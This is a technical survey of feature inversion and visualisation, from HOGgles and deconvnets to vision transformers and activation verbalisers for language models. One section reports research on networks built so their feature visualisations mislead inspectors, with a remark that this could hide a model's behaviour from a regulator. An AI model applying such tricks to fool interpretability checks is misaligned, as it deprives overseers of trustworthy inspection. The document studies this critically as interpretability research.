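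This shows that people will report an object on very weak evidence, and that they look for what they expect. The vectors they chose resembled cars slightly more than the others, so it doesn't show that they invent the object entirely. When Vondrick and colleagues used such averages to classify real photographs, most of the averages did significantly better than chance. For televisions, the HOG average reached an average precision of 27%, compared with 2.6% for chance. A viewer who sees a car in the water may likewise be responding to something real in the vector that is too faint to justify the detector's high confidence.

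There are good replies to part of this criticism. Each dictionary element covers only 5 by 5 cells, so no single element can contribute a whole car to a larger picture. The overall arrangement of the pieces has to come from HOG. The experiment with people as detectors also shows that the dictionaries don't turn everything into cars. If they did, workers couldn't have told the true windows from the false ones, and their average precision would have been near 0.2 instead of 0.83.

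But the 0.83 also weakens the gallery as evidence, because it means workers looking at the inverted pictures could tell most of the detector's false car detections from its correct ones. The gallery shows a selection of the most confident mistakes, and Vondrick and colleagues don't report what proportion of all false alarms look as convincing.

A more direct test would be to search for a real photograph of a car whose HOG vector nearly matches that of the water. Tatu and colleagues built pairs of matching images, but these don't provide such a test because, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi, they depend on fine, carefully structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural photographs.

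HOGgles can still help with diagnosis. For example, it clearly shows one effect of block normalisation in a photograph of a man in a dark room. The background looks black to a person, but in the inverted picture a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear behind him, because HOG amplifies the faint edges in the shadows. Anyone with the photograph can check this by brightening it. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who commented on the work for MIT News, thought it was valuable because it got students to look at images again and let researchers see whether the computer "even had any chance".

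### Several pictures for one vector

Because many images fit the same vector, the 2015 version searches for N images that all match y but differ from one another. Vondrick and colleagues write the condition with extra variables that drop out at the optimum, leaving

$$\min_{x_1,\ldots,x_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(x_i)-y\rVert_2^2+\gamma\sum_{j<i}\left(x_i^{T}A\,x_j\right)^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the images fit the vector. The second is the diversity term, a penalty on pairs of images that are too similar, and γ sets its strength. A larger γ gives more varied images that fit less well.

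The matrix A determines what counts as similar. If A is the identity matrix, the penalty multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds up the products and squares the total. For images of two pixels, again written as differences from grey, (1, 1) and (1, 1) have a penalty of (1 + 1)² = 4, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a penalty of (1 − 1)² = 0. Squaring gives an image and its photographic negative, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same penalty as two identical images, because they have the same shapes. Without the square, their penalty would be −2 and they would count as the most different of the three pairs. Other choices of A compare only the edges, only the average colours or only one region of the image.

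Solving for all the images at once is too hard, so the program finds them one at a time. It finds the first with the paired dictionaries, then searches for a second that fits the vector but differs from the first, and so on. When γ is zero, this procedure reduces to the 2013 method. Vondrick and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to get variety. Adding random noise to the vector usually gave nearly identical images, and forbidding dictionary elements that had already been used gave images that no longer matched the vector.

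For HOG, the new method found only small differences between inversions. When it inverts a photograph of a man, his head and a vertical edge in the background move by less than the width of a cell from one inversion to the next.

The photograph of the water matches the water's vector but doesn't look like a car, so the case against HOG is weaker than it would be if every matching image did. The program is unlikely to find that photograph, because it builds all its pictures from the same dictionaries. It can show that a vector is ambiguous by producing pictures that look different, but if they look alike, the dictionaries may be the reason. The 2015 paper also shows the false alarms as before, with one picture for each.

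### Replacing HOG

Vondrick and colleagues ended the 2013 paper by predicting that features capturing both finer details and higher-level information would greatly improve detection. In the 2015 version, they pointed to recent advances from richer features that neural networks had learned from photographs.

In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) came close to testing whether HOG was at fault by keeping the general design of the deformable part model and replacing HOG with features from a neural network. The table gives average precision, in per cent, on the 2007 PASCAL test. The last column is for R-CNN, which proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one with a network, here after further training on the detection task.

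| Class | Part model, HOG | Part model, network features | R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 23.0 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Chair | 20.0 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| Person | 43.2 | 53.7 | 58.7 |
| Car | 58.2 | 56.5 | 74.2 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 33.7 | 45.2 | 58.5 |

The new features raised the mean score by 11.5 points, which supports the prediction. But the score fell slightly on cars, the class in the original puzzle. The experiment with people had suggested that cars were the class closest to HOG's limit, so new features should have raised their score. Car detection did improve with R-CNN, but R-CNN changed much more than the features.

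The comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the features. The network had learned them from 1.2 million labelled photographs, so the new detector also benefited from far more training data. Girshick and colleagues also changed the training procedure, using badly placed boxes around real objects as examples of what not to detect. With the usual negative examples, the mean was 38.8, so more than half of the gain depended on this change.

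Other work suggests that the detector's model also mattered. In *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) kept HOG but gave the detector more templates per class, for instance for different views of a car, and grouped the training examples by appearance. Performance improved considerably. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* reports that Savalle and Tsogkas put network features into a part model in 2014, which did far better than HOG but considerably worse than R-CNN. Detectors were limited by HOG, but also by the models built on it and the amount of training data.

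The new features were no easier to read than HOG, and they had no traditional glyph. Vondrick and colleagues used their paired dictionaries to invert features from the last convolutional layer (the last stage that retains positions in the image) of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The inverted pictures were blurred but kept the rough shapes and colours of the originals. When they generated several pictures per vector, the colour version of the diversity term slightly changed the hue of a cat and the floor beneath it, and the edge version slightly shifted the outlines of a bird and a person.

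## Inverting the features of neural networks, 2013 to 2026

Anyone can work out what HOG discards by reading the rules it follows, but a neural network learns its features in training and has no such rules to read. In 2012 AlexNet won a competition for classifying photographs with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and nobody could explain in much detail how it classified them. Researchers soon began turning the features of such networks back into pictures.

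AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each of its first five layers, CONV1 to CONV5, slides small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some layers max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small square. In the last three layers, FC6 to FC8, every number depends on the whole image. FC8 has 1,000 numbers, one score per class. Researchers call a single number or a whole feature map a unit, and its value for a given image is its activation.

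Papers use the word "visualisation" for three tasks that answer different questions:

| Task | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | All the numbers that one layer computes from a photograph | An image that produces roughly the same numbers |
| Activation maximisation | One unit | An image that makes its activation as high as possible |
| Deconvolution | One activation in one photograph | A picture of the pattern in the photograph that caused it |

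### Running the network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced single activations back to pixels with a program they called a deconvnet:

1. Run the photograph through the network. Whenever max pooling keeps the largest number in a square, record its position.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each number back in its recorded position, with zeros around it.
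4. Replace negative numbers with zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, so that each number spreads out into the pattern its filter looks for.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

They did this for the nine photographs that activated each feature map most strongly. For one feature map, the deconvnet pictures all showed the grass in the background, though the nine photographs had little in common at first sight. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs.

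The pictures also revealed problems in AlexNet's design. Its first filters captured very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second layer showed false patterns because the filters moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the step, and the network classified photographs more accurately. This is unusually solid evidence that a visualisation was useful, because the improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the pictures.

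They checked the method by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered the region that the deconvnet picture showed, the activation dropped sharply. But the positions recorded in step 3 come from the photograph and help make the result look like a piece of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that because a deconvnet uses this extra information from the layers below, it can't show what information a layer preserves.

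Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that a deconvnet almost calculates a gradient, which measures how much the activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The two differ only at the ReLU steps. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU were 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the signals coming back are −4, 5 and 1. The gradient blocks the second signal because the original input was negative, leaving −4, 0 and 1. The deconvnet blocks the first because the signal itself is negative, leaving 0, 5 and 1. It therefore drops signals that would show what lowered the activation.

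### The image that excites a unit most

Simonyan and colleagues also generated images from no photograph at all. Erhan and colleagues had introduced activation maximisation in 2009, and Simonyan's group applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. For a class c with score S_c, they looked for the image I that maximises

$$S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises pixels far from the average. For a linear classifier, with S_c(I) = w·I, we can solve this by hand. The gradient is w − 2λI, and setting it to zero gives I = w/2λ, so the best image is simply a picture of the weights. A deep network has no such formula. The program starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to raise the score, as training does with the weights.

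They maximised the score rather than the probability that the network computes from it, because a program can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and both score 2, "cat" has a probability of 50%. Lowering the score for "dog" to −2 raises the probability of "cat" to 98% without making the image any more like a cat. The resulting class images are recognisable but odd, and mix several aspects of an object's appearance in one picture.

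### Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion

For inversion, the target is the full set of numbers Φ₀ that a layer computes from a real photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and use gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}+\lambda_\alpha\sum_{i,j}|x_{i,j}|^{\alpha}+\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

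The first term is the mismatch between the features. Dividing by the norm of Φ₀ puts every layer on the same scale, and σ, the average norm of a natural image, rescales x to the range of brightness that the network was trained on.

The second term is the norm prior. With α = 6, it penalizes ordinary pixels lightly and extreme ones heavily, which keeps the brightness within bounds. The third term is total variation, which favors smooth areas and which D'Angelo and colleagues had used to invert binary descriptors. In its usual form, with β = 1, the penalty for a rise of ten levels is 10 whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of one. On networks with max pooling, this produced isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 10 for the ten steps, so the spikes disappear, but real edges fade as well.

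A picture of two pixels is enough to show how much depends on the prior. Write the pixels as differences from middle grey, and let the descriptor be the single number 2x₁ + x₂. If that number is 15, every pair on a line fits perfectly, including (7, 1), (5, 5) and (3, 9). The priors choose among them:

| Prior | Chosen picture |
|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares, as in Simonyan's penalty | (6, 3) |
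| Smallest sum of sixth powers | about (5.2, 4.5) |
| Smallest squared difference between neighbours | (5, 5) |

The left pixel is twice as bright as the right one in one picture and equally bright in another, and the descriptor doesn't determine which picture is correct. A prior can also produce a picture that doesn't match the descriptor exactly. If we minimize the squared mismatch plus the sum of the squared pixel values, weighted equally, we get (5, 2.5), whose descriptor is 12.5 instead of 15.

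The same trade-off appears in the results for AlexNet. The table gives the mismatch after inversion for three weights on total variation, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two photographs.

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| CONV3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| CONV5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| FC6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
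| FC8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the prior's weight for each layer partly by eye. They used 50 for CONV5 and above, although 0.5 matched the target features more closely, because the weaker prior produced images that barely resembled anything natural. They conclude that many unnatural images produce the target features. Without the prior, a viewer would therefore recognise nothing in the upper layers' images.

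With the chosen weights, pictures from the first few layers are close to the original photograph, and those from the other convolutional layers are still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. From FC6 upwards, the pictures show parts like those in the photograph, but arranged differently. For example, a photograph of a flamingo comes out as several flamingos of different sizes in different places. FC8 has the lowest error in the table but gives some of the least faithful pictures, because the error measures only how well a picture's features match the photograph's, and many different pictures produce matching features at FC8.

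On HOG, this method had an error of 28%, less than half that of HOGgles. Part of the error arose because the 31-number version of HOG gives a pixel's whole vote to one direction bin. When Mahendran and Vedaldi split the vote between two bins, as the original HOG does, the error fell to 11%. SIFT descriptors computed across the whole image also had an error of 11% but gave sharper pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed this difference to HOG's heavier block normalisation.

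### Predicting the average photograph

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to turn features into pixels. It learns from pairs of photographs and feature vectors, and training minimises the squared difference between its picture and the real photograph. Many photographs can share a vector, so the picture that minimises this error is their average:

$$\hat f(\phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[x\mid\phi=\phi_0\right]$$

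In the two-pixel example, suppose half the training photographs whose descriptor is 15 are (7, 1) and the other half are (3, 9). Guessing (7, 1) gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 + 64 = 80 the other half, or 40 on average. Guessing the average, (5, 5), gives an error of 4 + 16 = 20 every time. The trained network would therefore return a flat grey patch, although all of those photographs contain an edge. Its pictures are blurred where photographs with the same features differ and sharp where they agree.

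Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one inversion network for each layer of AlexNet. Once trained, each network took about 5 milliseconds per inversion on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for gradient descent. The pixel error roughly doubled between CONV5 and FC6, but even the pictures reconstructed from FC8 had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places.

That seems to contradict the scattered flamingos. A likely explanation is that the two methods treat small numbers differently. A picture can match the FC8 scores to within 8.5% and still lack a detail that affects them only slightly, whereas a network trained to predict pixels learns to use any number that helps. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this with a photograph of a red apple, which they recoloured green and blue, and they could recover the colour from the FC8 scores each time. The reconstruction got worse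 when they kept only the five highest scores, but it hardly changed when they deleted those five and kept the other 995.

The colours in their HOG pictures came from the training photographs, but that objection doesn't apply to the apple. Blue apples are rare, so the inversion network could hardly have guessed the blue from the shape. However, the classifier's prediction is just the class with the highest score, and most of what the inversion recovers from FC8 is in numbers that play no direct part in that prediction.

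Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero value in FC6 and FC7 with the same constant and got almost the same pictures, so nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were active. To measure how much of the lost detail was due to AlexNet's training, they also let AlexNet's own weights change to help with reconstruction. The errors in the upper layers fell sharply, which showed that these layers could hold more detail than they kept when trained for classification.

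*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) pointed out that averaging made the pictures too smooth, and replaced the pixel-by-pixel comparison with one that also uses a network's features. The resulting pictures are sharper and easier to recognise, but blur no longer shows which parts are uncertain.

### Testing the pictures on people

Activation maximisation became the more popular technique, and by 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues had refined it to produce images of eyes, fur and buildings. As with rule models, researchers developed the method for years before anyone measured whether it helped people. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared these synthetic images with a simple alternative, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

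Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least. They then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. People who saw no reference images were right about half the time, roughly what they would get by guessing.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| One synthetic image | 65% |
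| One photograph | 73% |

The first two figures come from ten people. The last two come from a second experiment with 23 people, which varied the number and kind of reference images. They cover only the condition with one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. People were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and people did not do significantly better on units that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones. The synthetic images clearly carried information about the units, but photographs found by searching a collection carried more.

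Photographs had one advantage in this test. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most show whole dogs, and a participant who wrongly concludes that it responds to dogs will still pick the right photograph. Defenders of synthetic images had argued that these images isolate what actually activates a unit. Comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to test that claim. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which version would activate the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes would choose the version with the eyes uncovered.

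Each group had 50 online participants. People who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time, and people who saw photographs or a mixture did equally well. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the version in which the main object is less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares had a fixed size and often hid too little or too much, which may have made high scores impossible. Even so, the test was designed to check whether synthetic images are better at isolating causes, and the results didn't support that claim.

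Developers of newer methods have adopted the test. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) recruited 191 people to compare several kinds of synthetic image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which analyses responses from 174 participants, reports that the kind of image significantly affected their accuracy. But all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class. People need more help with the hidden layers, where nobody knows in advance what a unit responds to.

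### Pictures made to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how they classified photographs. Suppose a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D to doughnuts. They added a detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combined the three into a new unit. With a large constant k, its activation is

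$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F-k(1-E))$$

If k is 1,000 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 12, D = 1 and E = 1, the first part is 0 and A is 12, so the unit behaves exactly like F. But activation maximisation starts from noise, so E is 0, the second part is 0 and A equals D. The program then raises A by drawing a doughnut. With a filter in the shape of the Mona Lisa in place of D, it draws the Mona Lisa instead.

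Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of a network, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found a way to do it without a detector. Synthetic images usually drive units to much higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any level a photograph can cause. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change.

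A company could in theory use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, but Geirhos and colleagues consider this rarely plausible and offer it mainly as a proof of concept. Their other experiment uses an ordinary network. If a synthetic "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the layers. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only after that. The network gives the synthetic cat a high score for "cat" but processes it largely differently from photographs of cats.

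They also proved that no refinement of activation maximisation can guarantee a reliable picture of an unknown unit, because a function's highest and lowest points don't determine the rest. Two pixels are again enough. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and compare

$$f=0.9x_1+0.1x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

Both f and g are highest, at 1, when the two pixels are white, and lowest, at 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the left pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who has seen only the visualisations can't tell whether the activation for that image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Neural networks can behave in far more complicated ways than these two functions.

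The theorem concerns guarantees, and synthetic images may be more reliable for real units than in the worst case. Participants who saw these images in the 2020 experiment were right 82% of the time, so the images must sometimes reflect a unit's behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues consider the images useful for exploring a network but advise against relying on them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend always looking at real photographs as well, though other researchers have shown that the selection of those photographs can also be manipulated.

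No published rebuttal of the theorem seems to exist, but developers have worked on the underlying problem. *VITAL* (2025) acknowledges that existing methods often produce artefacts and irrelevant patterns. It makes the features of the synthetic image follow the same distribution as those of real photographs, which directly addresses the different routes that synthetic and real images take through the network. The theorem still applies, because the result is still a picture of what excites the unit, and two different units can have the same picture.

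Inversion is less prone to some of these problems. Its target is activations that a real photograph produced, so it doesn't push units beyond their normal range. A hidden detector that recognises synthetic images could still interfere with it.

### Vision transformers and generative priors

Most recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches, represent each patch by a vector called a token, and repeatedly update every token using information from the others. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trained a network to turn the final tokens back into pixels, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox had done for AlexNet. Its most informative comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which the paper treats as having the same structure, size and training data but different training objectives. SigLIP is trained to match photographs with captions,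 while SigLIP2 has additional objectives based on the image itself. Features from image-based objectives preserved more structural detail. For a fixed design, features computed on a finer grid also kept more visual information.

The paper also edits the features and reconstructs images from them. It finds that changes to an image's colour channels, such as swapping red and blue, correspond to orthogonal transformations of the tokens. These change the direction of vectors but preserve their lengths and the angles between them, as when (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). Applying the same transformation to every token recolours the reconstructed image. This is better evidence than a picture alone because it predicts what an edit will do. The trained inverse could still hide details of the edited features that are unlike anything in its training data.

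Gradient-based inversion has had more uneven results on these models. *Readout Representation* (2025) uses a deep image prior, which generates an image with an initially untrained network and adjusts the network's weights until the features match. A convolutional network's structure favours natural-looking images even before training, so the method does not need a prior learned from photos. The paper also tests how much noise can be added to the features before the image becomes unrecognisable. The method reconstructed images from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, but was unstable for CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. For CLIP, it often returned a single flat colour, whichever layer it started from.

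When inverting the first layers of CLIP produces only a flat colour, the cause is more likely a failed search than lost information, since the early layers of other networks preserve nearly all the information in an image. Researchers therefore need a second inversion method, or some other test, before concluding from a bad picture that information is missing.

Diffusion models, the image generators that turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, provide a much stronger prior. *FeatInv* (2025) uses one to map features back to images, with the features of each region guiding the generation. In the two-pixel example, such a model would return (7, 1) on one run and (3, 9) on another, and never the flat average (5, 5) or a pair that doesn't occur in photographs. If the generator has learned the right distribution, a researcher can run it many times and see what stays the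 same. But each picture looks equally convincing everywhere, even in the parts that the generator made up, whereas the uncertain parts of the older pictures looked uncertain.

### From activations back to text

The same question arises for language models. Many search systems store an embedding of each document, a vector chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush, 2023) recovered many short passages word for word from their embeddings. Its program guesses the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target and corrects the guess. Companies should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves. Weinzaepfel and colleagues had given a similar warning about SIFT descriptors.

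In 2025 Nikolaou and colleagues argued that two different prompts never produce the same activations in a language model, so the exact prompt can in principle be recovered from the activations. HOG gives a photograph and a brighter copy the same vector by design, but a language model has no step designed to merge prompts, and thousands of decimal numbers leave plenty of room for every prompt to have its own vector.

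If the claim is right, inversion can't reveal what a language model discards, because strictly speaking the model discards nothing. Recovering a word exactly also doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes the activation a = x₁ + 0.001x₂, and answers "yes" if a is above 0.5. The four possible input pairs give 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so anyone who knows a can recover both inputs exactly. But the answer depends only on x₁. To find that out, a researcher has to change the inputs or the activation and see whether the answer changes.

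Other researchers have tried to describe activations in plain language. They pass an activation from the model under study to a second language model, the verbaliser, and ask it questions such as what the text is about. Ideally, the verbaliser would report information that isn't in the prompt, such as knowledge stored in the first model or what that model is about to do. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether existing verbalisers do this by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering the benchmark questions from that text alone. This method scored about as well as the verbalisers, so a good score on these benchmarks may only mean that the activations contain the input.

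A second difficulty is that the verbaliser has its own knowledge. If the prompt mentions France and the verbaliser answers "Paris", either model could have supplied the capital. To find out which had, the researchers trained the first model on facts that the verbaliser had never seen. In an invented example, the first model has learned that the capital of Velland is Orm, and its prompt mentions only Velland. A verbaliser that reads the first model's knowledge should answer "Orm". The tests indicated that verbalisers may fail on such questions unless the input text already contains the answer.

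Verbalisers also hallucinate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the task between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the second answers questions about the reconstruction without seeing the activation. A reader can inspect the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. Across six kinds of text, the method beat the strongest competitor by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist and up to 9.3 at recovering details. The gains came from training the first model to prefer better reconstructions over worse ones, and did not appear when it was only trained on a selection of good reconstructions.

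This makes wrong answers easier to trace, but it limits the verbaliser to what the prompt contained. Someone who had intercepted activations without the prompt would learn a great deal from it, but a researcher studying a model usually has the prompt and wants to know what the model did with it. A perfect reconstruction of the prompt about Velland would include "Velland" but not the capital.
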